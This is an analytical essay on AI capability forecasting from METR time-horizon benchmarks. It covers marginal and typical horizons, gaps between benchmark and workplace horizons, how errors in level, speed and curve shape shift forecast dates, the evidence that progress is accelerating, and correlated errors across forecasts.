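Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and an AI succeeds on 99% of the easy ones, 80% of the average ones and 14% of the hard ones. Its typical 80% horizon is one hour. But it completes only 64% of one-hour tasks overall, because the hard tasks lower the average much more than the easy ones raise it. Its marginal 80% horizon is therefore shorter than an hour. At 50% the two definitions agree, because the effects of the easy and hard tasks cancel.

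Moss found that the marginal 80% horizon was about ten times shorter than the typical one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes, while METR had published 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had calculated something close to the typical horizon and so had overstated AI capability at 80% success roughly tenfold.

Kwa and Barry disputed this in the comments. Kwa replied that METR fits the curve to all attempts at all tasks, without calculating an average difficulty for each length, so easy and hard tasks of about one hour both affect the curve's height there. Their spread flattens the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon. METR's method should therefore already come close to the marginal definition. Its figure for what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, between Moss's typical figure of about 110 minutes and marginal figure of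 5 minutes.

Barry agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to use, but built a similar statistical model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human completion times were guessed rather than measured. If someone guesses one hour for a task that takes five, Moss's model treats it as an unusually hard one-hour task. Errors in the guesses then look like variation in difficulty, which makes the marginal horizon too short. Barry used only tasks with measured times when calculating horizons.

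Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but still doubted that the figure was marginal, because METR doesn't explicitly average over task difficulty.

Later work by Nguyen and Fithian supports METR's view of the size of the error. One of their models averages over the spread in difficulty, as Moss recommends. For the strongest AIs, its success curves are almost the same as those from a simple logistic model with a common slope. If ignoring the spread had inflated 80% horizons tenfold, the two sets of curves should be far apart.

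The distinction between typical and marginal horizons is still useful because a forecaster who builds an item response model and forgets the averaging step could make a tenfold error. METR probably didn't make that error, and the evidence doesn't justify dividing its published 80% horizons by ten. Barry's results suggest that those horizons may instead be too short for tasks with well-measured times.

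### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve also assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with 26 AIs and 228 tasks. In place of log t they used a flexible curve f, the same for every AI, which could rise quickly for some task lengths and slowly for others. The basic equation was

log-odds of success = α − β f(log t)

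where α is the AI's ability. The curve came out close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, tasks that take a person half an hour are only slightly harder for AIs than tasks that take a few minutes.

An AI's 50% horizon is the task length t at which β f(log t) equals α. Where f is almost flat, as it is in that range, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

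To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They compared two versions of their approach with the method that had done best in Barry's tests, a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with three weightings of the tasks. Both versions had better average scores than the logistic curve on all 12 measures.

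Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual AIs the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for it comes mainly from pooling the AIs. The estimates for the strongest AIs hardly changed, but forecasts could still go wrong because difficulty may not rise steadily with length among tasks longer than 30 hours. Another range where longer tasks are barely harder would make horizons rise sharply without much gain in ability.

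Nguyen and Fithian also found that the ability scores α they estimated match METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own time horizon estimates do. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of relative ability even where its conversion into minutes is off. An analyst could trust the chart's ranking of two GPT-4-era AIs without trusting either horizon.

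Their data also show that an AI's repeated attempts at a task add little information. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's attempts at the same task had the same result. If the attempts were independent, with the success rates from the common-slope curve, this would happen in only about 60% of cases. An AI with a 50% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts would get eight identical results less than 1% of the time.

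Part of the gap arises because the curve gives all tasks of the same length the same success rate. Suppose an AI always completes half of the one-hour tasks and never completes the other half. The curve gives each task a 50% chance of success, but repeated attempts at any one task always have the same result. The 83% therefore doesn't isolate how much one attempt at a task influences or resembles another. Either way, eight attempts at one task provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks. METR's bootstrap allows for this by redrawing tasks and task families as well as attempts. An interval that counted every attempt as independent evidence would be far too narrow.

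### Benchmark horizons and work inside companies

These corrections all concern how accurate the estimate is for tasks like METR's. The gap between those tasks and ordinary work may be much larger than these corrections, judging by Naam's ratios at 80% success, which are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Those ratios compare estimates for matching AIs. Naam also compared the companies' figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The choice of AI changes the gap by about a factor of four. Both comparisons also include the error from converting ECI scores into time horizons.

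OpenAI's figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often the agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

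METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough horizons. Using the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale, I calculate from the October figures a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, although calculating it requires extending the curve far below two hours. METR found a 50% horizon of a working week for the best AIs, which is nearly 20 times the 50% horizon calculated here, so the stricter 80% standard doesn't fully explain the gap.

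But OpenAI and METR measure different things. An agent that needs help partway through counts as a failure in OpenAI's figures for unaided work, even if the work gets done. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. If these are the same tasks as the 35% in the table, agents and people together completed more than 70% of them. METR's tasks are self-contained, with all the necessary instructions at the start, so an agent has less need for help.

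The human times used by OpenAI and METR also differ. OpenAI's bands are based on estimates of how long its tasks would take a person. People inside a company know its code and goals, while METR's testers lack that background. Kwa notes that engineers at AI companies would be faster than METR's testers. The same work might therefore count as one hour at OpenAI and several hours at METR, which would make OpenAI's horizons shorter even if the agents performed equally well.

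A company-wide horizon also depends on how often staff assign each kind of task. EconoTimes reports success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If staff respond to better agents by giving them harder work, the horizon could grow more slowly than the agents' capability.

An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to task length, such as missing permissions or unclear goals. Benchmark designers try to remove these impossible tasks, but workplaces can't. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope implied by OpenAI's October figures, that would cut the 80% horizon to about a third of its length. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon because it can't reach 80% at any task length.

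OpenAI's success rates may also be too high or too low because its charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as The Rundown AI notes. For example, if a fifth of all tasks had uncertain outcomes, a reported success rate of 46% could mean a true rate of anywhere from 37% to 57%.

Naam cites Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon as the source of the company's figure. The accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Those findings are consistent with short horizons for unaided work, but they concern the speed of the whole research process. AI could do many short tasks very well and still leave that speed almost unchanged if people remain the bottleneck.

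A gap of 33 to 41 times is also within the range METR has found between different kinds of benchmark. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer's visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. The companies' data are therefore good evidence that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of task an agent can complete unaided in an ordinary research job. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Nor is 33 a general correction factor, because it combines differences in the work, the human times, the rules about help and the conversion from ECI scores.

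Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. The figures in the table suggest that this depends heavily on the chosen success rate. From March to October, the implied 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, while the implied 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Agents became much better at long tasks, but because the curve of success rate against task length is flatter, most of that gain was on tasks longer than the 80% horizon. A forecast of what agents can sometimes finish could therefore start from a workplace measure that is rising quickly, while a forecast of what companies can safely leave to them would start from one that has barely changed.

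## How errors in level, speed and curve shape move the forecast date

If benchmark time horizons are 33 times as long as workplace ones, that error in level may still move the forecast date by only a year or two, because the date depends on the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in the speed of growth or the shape of the curve can move it further.

### Errors in the level

Suppose the frontier time horizon is H₀ at time t₀ and doubles every D months. At a later time t it is

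H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

Setting this equal to a target H* and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the date T at which the horizon reaches the target:

T = t₀ + D × log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. In Kwa and colleagues' forecast from early 2025, it was 7.6.

If every measured horizon is k times the true one, the measured trend runs parallel to the true trend on a logarithmic chart, so the doubling time D is still right. But the forecaster counts log₂(k) too few doublings, which makes the date too early by D × log₂(k). This error is the same number of months whether the target is week-long or year-long tasks.

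| Horizons too long by a factor of | Date too early, if D is 7 months | Date too early, if D is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (Kwa's estimate for different timing conventions) | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2.3 (ErnestScribbler's systematic error) | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 33 (Naam's ratio for OpenAI) | 35 months | 18 months |

In 2025, METR argued that its forecast was robust because a tenfold error in level would change the arrival date by only about two years. Faster growth has since halved both that change and the expected wait, so the error is as large relative to the wait as before. In the 2025 forecast, a tenfold error would add 3.3 doublings to the expected 7.6, making the wait 43% longer whatever the doubling time.

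Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* defines an 80% horizon in two ways, which allows a check on the formula. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 21 minutes on the typical definition and 0.8 minutes on the marginal one, which differ by a factor of about 26. With Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, that difference should move the forecast date by 20 months. The typical and marginal dates in Moss's exponential forecast are 20 months apart, both for an 80% horizon of a month of work (February 2029 and October 2030) and for one of 125 years (December 2032 and August 2034).

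### Errors in the speed

An error in the doubling time affects every doubling still to come, so it grows with the distance to the target. If the forecaster uses a doubling time of D′ when the true one is D, and the starting horizon is also too long by a factor of k, the total error is

(D′ − D) × log₂(H*/H₀) − D′ × log₂(k)

Here H₀ is the true starting horizon, and a positive result means that the forecast date is too late.

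Suppose a forecaster in March 2026 starts from METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and assumes a doubling time of seven months, but the true values are eight hours and four months.

| Target | Forecast wait | True wait | Error from speed | Error from level | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 26.6 months | 17.5 months | +13.2 months | −4.1 months | +9.1 months |
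| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 51.7 months | 31.9 months | +23.9 months | −4.1 months | +19.8 months |

The forecaster overestimates what current AIs can do and underestimates how fast they are improving, and these errors partly cancel. For tasks of about 21 hours, they would cancel completely. The forecaster could therefore predict exactly when AIs will be able to do 21-hour tasks and still be wrong by 20 months about year-long ones.

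For a threshold ten doublings away, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the forecast date as much as a twofold error in the level does. Forecasts of distant thresholds therefore need a much more accurate estimate of speed than of level.

### When an error in the level changes the speed

In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring about the speed. Counting failed human attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would bring a threshold forward by only one or two months. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.

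That stability depends on the errors affecting early and late AIs about equally. Suppose instead that the measured horizon is c × H^b, where H is the true horizon. The constant c multiplies every horizon by the same factor, as k did before. The exponent b changes the measured doubling time from D to D/b. If b is 1.2, progress looks 20% faster than it is.

ErnestScribbler identifies one possible source of compression but could not test it without more data from METR. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks. Horizons would then be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

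Kwa has argued that errors related to task length would have little effect on the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If an error grew gradually with task length and reached a factor of two for the longest tasks, the doubling time would change by about 8%. But Kwa also cites Tom Cunningham's objection that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in the guessed times could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. Over a period with only five doublings, the same factor-of-two error would change the doubling time by about 20%.

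Errors that affect only the newest AIs move the forecast date more than errors that affect all AIs equally. Barry's correction for noisy human times shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but had little effect on AIs before Opus 4.5. Suppose the horizon appears to have doubled six times in two years, or once every four months. If the latest measurement needs that correction and the earliest is right, the horizon really doubled 5.4 times, or once every 4.5 months. A forecast for a target that appears to be ten doublings away would then be almost eight months too early. If every horizon had been too long by the same factor, the forecast would be less than three months too early. A trend fitted to many AIs would shift less than in this two-point example, but in the same direction.

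The measured speed of a trend can depend on the tasks used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on its old task suite and 131 days on the new one, although about two-thirds of the new suite's tasks came from the old. The change of suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. For a target ten doublings away, the new doubling time gives a forecast date about 11 months earlier.

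Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated this stretch by regressing the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one for seven AIs with horizons on both suites. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplied all horizons by the same factor. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing METR's old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new estimate.

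Seven AIs is a very small sample. Leaving out one at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so no single AI produces the result, but Costa calculates that the comparison could reliably detect only stretches of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch, which matters a lot for distant thresholds, would take about 31 AIs. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, but noise in them tends to flatten the slope. Errors common to both suites pull it towards 1, so the true stretch may be larger than the estimate.

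METR considers the new suite better overall, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend. Neither suite is therefore a true scale for correcting the other, and a forecaster who uses the new doubling time is forecasting results on tasks like those in the new suite.

Whether a new benchmark shifts the old scale or stretches it can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six AIs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 using log-odds, 1.31 using percentages and 1.98 using logarithms of the scores.

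The definition of a horizon can change the speed much more than that. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The human-relative horizon is the task length at which the success curves of AIs and people cross. If the two curves are nearly parallel there, a small improvement by the AI moves the crossing a long way, and if the AI is more reliable at every length, the curves never cross. An AI can therefore reach human level in this sense long before its 50% horizon reaches several years.

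If workplace horizons are falling further behind benchmark horizons, as Naam claims, the error would also grow over time. A constant 33-fold gap delays the forecast date by 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and a widening gap would delay it further. Naam bases this claim on OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. The success rates that EconoTimes reported for March and October also suggest a widening gap, over a longer period. Converted with METR's formula, they give a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months and an 80% horizon that doubled only about every 23 months. The 80% horizon would need about five doublings to grow from 16 minutes to a working day, which would take a year and a half at METR's pace but more than nine years at the slower one. The slower pace is too uncertain to serve as a forecast, because it comes from just four success rates and small changes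 in them would alter it a great deal. But it shows that adding 18 months to a benchmark forecast may be far too small a correction for reliable, unaided work.

### The shape of the curve

A forecaster who knew all the past horizons exactly would still have to choose a curve. Moss fitted four curves to METR's data. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential is a straight line, the quadratic bends upwards, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve levels off. They fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting data left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and their Brier scores were nearly identical.

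The table gives Moss's average dates for two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. The longer horizon, 125 years of work, is a possible threshold for fully automated coding.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
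| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The exponential and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for a month of work and 31 months apart for 125 years of work. Each interval assumes that its curve is right, so a forecaster who can't choose between them needs an interval of roughly 2028 to 2033 for the 125-year date, before allowing for the possibility that growth levels off. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as exact.

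Kwa replied that METR's older data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably favour the exponential or a power law that bends slightly upwards. When Moss added the older data, the four curves again fitted about equally well, though none captured a visible kink in the trend. The power-law fit gave no evidence of growth slower than exponential. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data gave no information about that date.

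The choice of curve has a large effect in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. One parameter sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Kwa notes that changing it can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over all of a company's coding, from 2028 to 2050. Kwa thinks there is a good argument for some acceleration, because an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon. But there is little data on how sharp the acceleration will be. A member of the group replied that a purely exponential trend gives 2035 with their own settings for the other parameters. They added that the model also allows growth slower than exponential, which can push the date back indefinitely.

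A simplified version shows why one parameter has so much influence. Suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, and the first takes D months. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

From a horizon of five hours, 125 years of work is 15.6 doublings away. If the first takes 4.3 months, the wait is:

- 5.6 years if every doubling takes equally long (r = 1)
- 2.9 years if each takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9)
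- 12 years if each takes 10% more time (r = 1.1)

With r = 0.9, the total cannot exceed 43 months however many doublings there are, so the exact threshold hardly matters. The three versions differ by at most a few months over two or three doublings, so it is hard to tell them apart in time to help a long-range forecast.

### How much the trend has sped up

The headline doubling time has fallen from seven months in 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. METR had already noted in its original work that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, though according to *METR Time Horizons* that estimate came from only six data points. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, then found doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025.

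| Published | Source | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | About 7 months since 2019 |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | 6.1 months in 2024; 4.4 months in 2025 |
| January 2026 | METR | 6.5 months since 2019; 4.3 since 2023; 2.9 since 2024 |
| November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues, as relayed by Faisal | 3.6 months |

The fall in METR's estimated doubling time from seven months to 3.6 exaggerates how much progress sped up between the two announcements. In January 2026, the estimate already ranged from 6.5 months to 2.9, depending on the first year of data included. November's figure of 3.6 months is within that range, so on its own it isn't evidence that progress sped up further during 2026. There is much stronger evidence that progress has been faster since 2024 than it was before.

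Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves predicted four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of model, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not establish an exact growth rate.

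On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in speed is hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models on the results. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

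Epoch's result is compatible with Moss's. Epoch found that progress sped up around 2024, while Moss's main data begin at about that time and don't show whether the pace has kept rising since. A single speed-up gives forecasters a new, shorter D to put into the date formula, but if the pace keeps rising, any fixed D will soon be too long.

The strongest evidence for a second change of pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the twofold speed-up in Anthropic's recent progress is relative to its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A threshold 40 months away at the old pace would be 20 months away at twice the pace, or 13 to 31 months away across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times.

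Outsiders can check only part of this. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz notes that, looking only at public models, one could argue that capability jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. Such a jump changes the level, so it would bring every threshold forward by the same number of months. Including unreleased models makes this explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. At that rate, the 40-month wait would shrink to about 25 months after the jump, well within METR's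 range.

Doubling the pace would cut a doubling time of 4.3 months to just over two months, much shorter than the latest figure of 3.6. These figures may be compatible, because METR's November update covers public models, while the assessment includes Anthropic's unreleased ones. A trend fitted over several years also averages recent progress with slower earlier progress. A forecaster who applies Anthropic's speed-up to the whole frontier assumes that other companies have sped up as much.

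Whether the pace will keep rising depends largely on what caused the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's conclusion that AI automation is probably the main reason progress has stayed at the faster pace. Progress also comes from computing power, so Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, the amount of work must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimate that they are already about 12 times as productive. If better AI keeps increasing that productivity gain, Cotra argues, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

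Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is now closer, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. The speed-up so far is evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold researchers back, but a shortage could still slow them later. Some recent gains also came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from extra research effort. Davidson considers the evidence for continuing acceleration real but not overwhelming. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

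The choice of speed now matters less for near thresholds than it did in 2025. From a horizon of one 40-hour week, a horizon of one month of work is only about two doublings away. It would be reached around mid-2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in early 2028, seven months later, if it doubles every seven months. In early 2025, the same choice moved the date by 26 months.

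## How shared benchmarks and trends correlate forecast errors

Forecasts that use the same wrong doubling time can agree closely and still be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes growth in training compute, benchmark saturation and longer time horizons as "multiple independent trend lines" that increase confidence when they converge. How much confidence their convergence should add depends on how independent their errors are.

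### The shared-error model

Suppose n forecasters predict the same thing, such as the date when AIs will reach a month-long time horizon. The error of forecast i is

e_i = b + λ_i s + u_i

- b is the common bias, which affects every forecast equally in case after case.
- s is the shared error, which varies from case to case with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- λ_i is the loading, or how strongly the shared error affects forecast i.
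- u_i is the forecast's own error, with a mean of 0 and no relation to s or to anyone else's own error.

If all forecasts have the same loading λ and the same variance of own error τ², each error has the variance σ² = λ² + τ². Any two errors are related only through s, so their correlation is ρ = λ²/σ². Averaging n forecasts divides the variance of the own errors by n but leaves the shared part whole:

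Variance of the average = λ² + τ²/n = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

If n forecasts have errors with equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, compared with σ²/n if the errors were independent. The correlated forecasts therefore reduce variance as much as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones would, which is the *effective number of forecasts*. When ρ is positive, this number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many forecasts are added.

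If ten forecasts each have a standard error of 12 months and their errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.8 independent forecasts, and their average has a standard error of 8.9 months. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 3.8 months. With a thousand forecasts at the same correlation, it would still be 8.5 months.

| Number of forecasts | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
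|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They described the upper limits on the precision of dependent sources as "remarkably low".

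Disagreement among the forecasters reflects only their individual errors, so it doesn't reveal the error they share. In the example, the individual errors have a standard deviation of 8.5 months. Someone who treated the ten dates as independent estimates would divide 8.5 by √10 and report an uncertainty of 2.7 months, less than a third of the true figure.

Averaging doesn't reduce the common bias, b. If all ten forecasters start from time horizons that are ten times too long, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, every date is 12 months too early and so is the average. A single outcome can't distinguish b from s, since both shift all the forecasts together. Distinguishing them requires many cases, over which s averages out and b remains.

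In practice loadings differ, and a forecast with a low loading can be more useful than its accuracy alone suggests. Two forecasts with an error correlation of 0.8 count as 1.11 independent forecasts. Adding a third forecast of the same kind raises this to 1.15, while adding an equally accurate one with unrelated errors raises it to 2.11 if the analyst weights the three optimally. The unrelated forecast could have errors nearly five times as large and still add as much as the third correlated one.

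Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found a pattern like this among five AI models that forecast 113 yes-or-no events. They looked for the best team of five forecasts, allowing more than one from the same model. Grok 4 was the third-best forecaster on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because other models in the pool could replace them. These differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It also measures how similar the forecasts were, not how similar their errors were.

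### When everything misses at once

The same model describes one forecaster's errors on several cases. In that setting, the correlation affects how often the errors all go in the same direction.

Suppose a forecaster gives median dates for five AI milestones, with normally distributed errors, no bias and ρ = 0.5. The shared part of each error, λs, then has the same variance as the individual part, u_i. Error i is positive when u_i is greater than −λs, so all five errors are positive exactly when −λs is the smallest of six independent draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that all five errors are positive is 1/6. With independent errors, it would be (1/2)⁵, or 1/32.

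For ten milestones, the two probabilities are 1/11 with correlated errors and 1/1,024 under independence. The gap also grows for larger misses. The chance that all five milestones arrive before the forecaster's 10th percentile is about 1 in 170, compared with 1 in 100,000 under independence.

Even when forecast errors are correlated, each forecast can be perfectly calibrated by itself, and on average 2.5 of five milestones should still arrive before their median dates. But a government that could cope with two dangerous capabilities arriving early might not cope with five, and it would badly underestimate the risk of all five arriving early if it multiplied their separate probabilities.

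### Where the sharing comes from

Much of the correlated error starts with the tasks. Every time horizon in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis depends on the same 228 tasks, so an error in the human completion times for those tasks can affect the estimates for dozens of AIs. The testing software is another shared input. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation system, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. A flaw in either system could change many scores together. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 AIs that had older ones, partly because some AIs were no longer available. Any trend that goes back to 2019 therefore still relies on older measurements.

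Forecasts also rely on test results from many of the same AIs. METR's original exponential trend is a regression line through 15 AIs that METR classed as state of the art, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). The line fits those points closely (R² = 0.98), but all forecasters who use it are relying on the same 15 points. Epoch AI's index includes many of the same AIs. If a company holds back its best model for six months, both the index and METR's time-horizon chart will show slower progress.

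Several published forecasts start from METR's results. The AI Futures Project's original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

| Forecast | What it takes from METR |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Doubling times for 2024 and 2025, used to update a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
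| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Time horizons, used to express a capability forecast in weeks of work |
| Cotra, January 2026 | The long-run doubling time, used as the starting point for an end-of-year forecast |
| *METR Time Horizons*, 2026 | Tenfold growth a year, used to suggest a median of three years to AGI |
| AI Futures Project, original model | Time horizons, used to set the requirements for an Automated Coder |

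Forecasting models can share structure as well as data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. If the original misrepresents how automation speeds up research, the simplified version may well do the same.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows forecasters relying on the same benchmark trend. They switched to METR's new task suite, added newly tested AIs, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The two still disagreed by about two years, but any fault in the new trend would make both dates wrong in the same direction. Some of the movement was not shared, because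 Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder, from three years to one.

An analyst can estimate the correlation from inputs like these before any outcome is known. For example, ten forecasters might all start from a 40-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. The shared doubling time has a standard error of one month. The shared starting horizon has a standard error of a factor of two, which shifts the forecast date by 3.6 months. Each forecaster's own choices, such as how to define the threshold, add an unrelated error of four months.

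| Target | Shared error from speed | Shared error from level | Own error | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 2.1 months | 3.6 months | 4 months | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 5.6 months | 3.6 months | 4 months | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 9.0 months | 3.6 months | 4 months | 0.85 | 1.2 |

The correlation rises with distance because the shared error from speed grows while the forecasters' own errors stay the same size. Agreement about a distant threshold is therefore weaker evidence than equally close agreement about a near one. If the forecasters' own errors also grew with distance, for instance because they chose different curves, the correlation would rise less or might fall.

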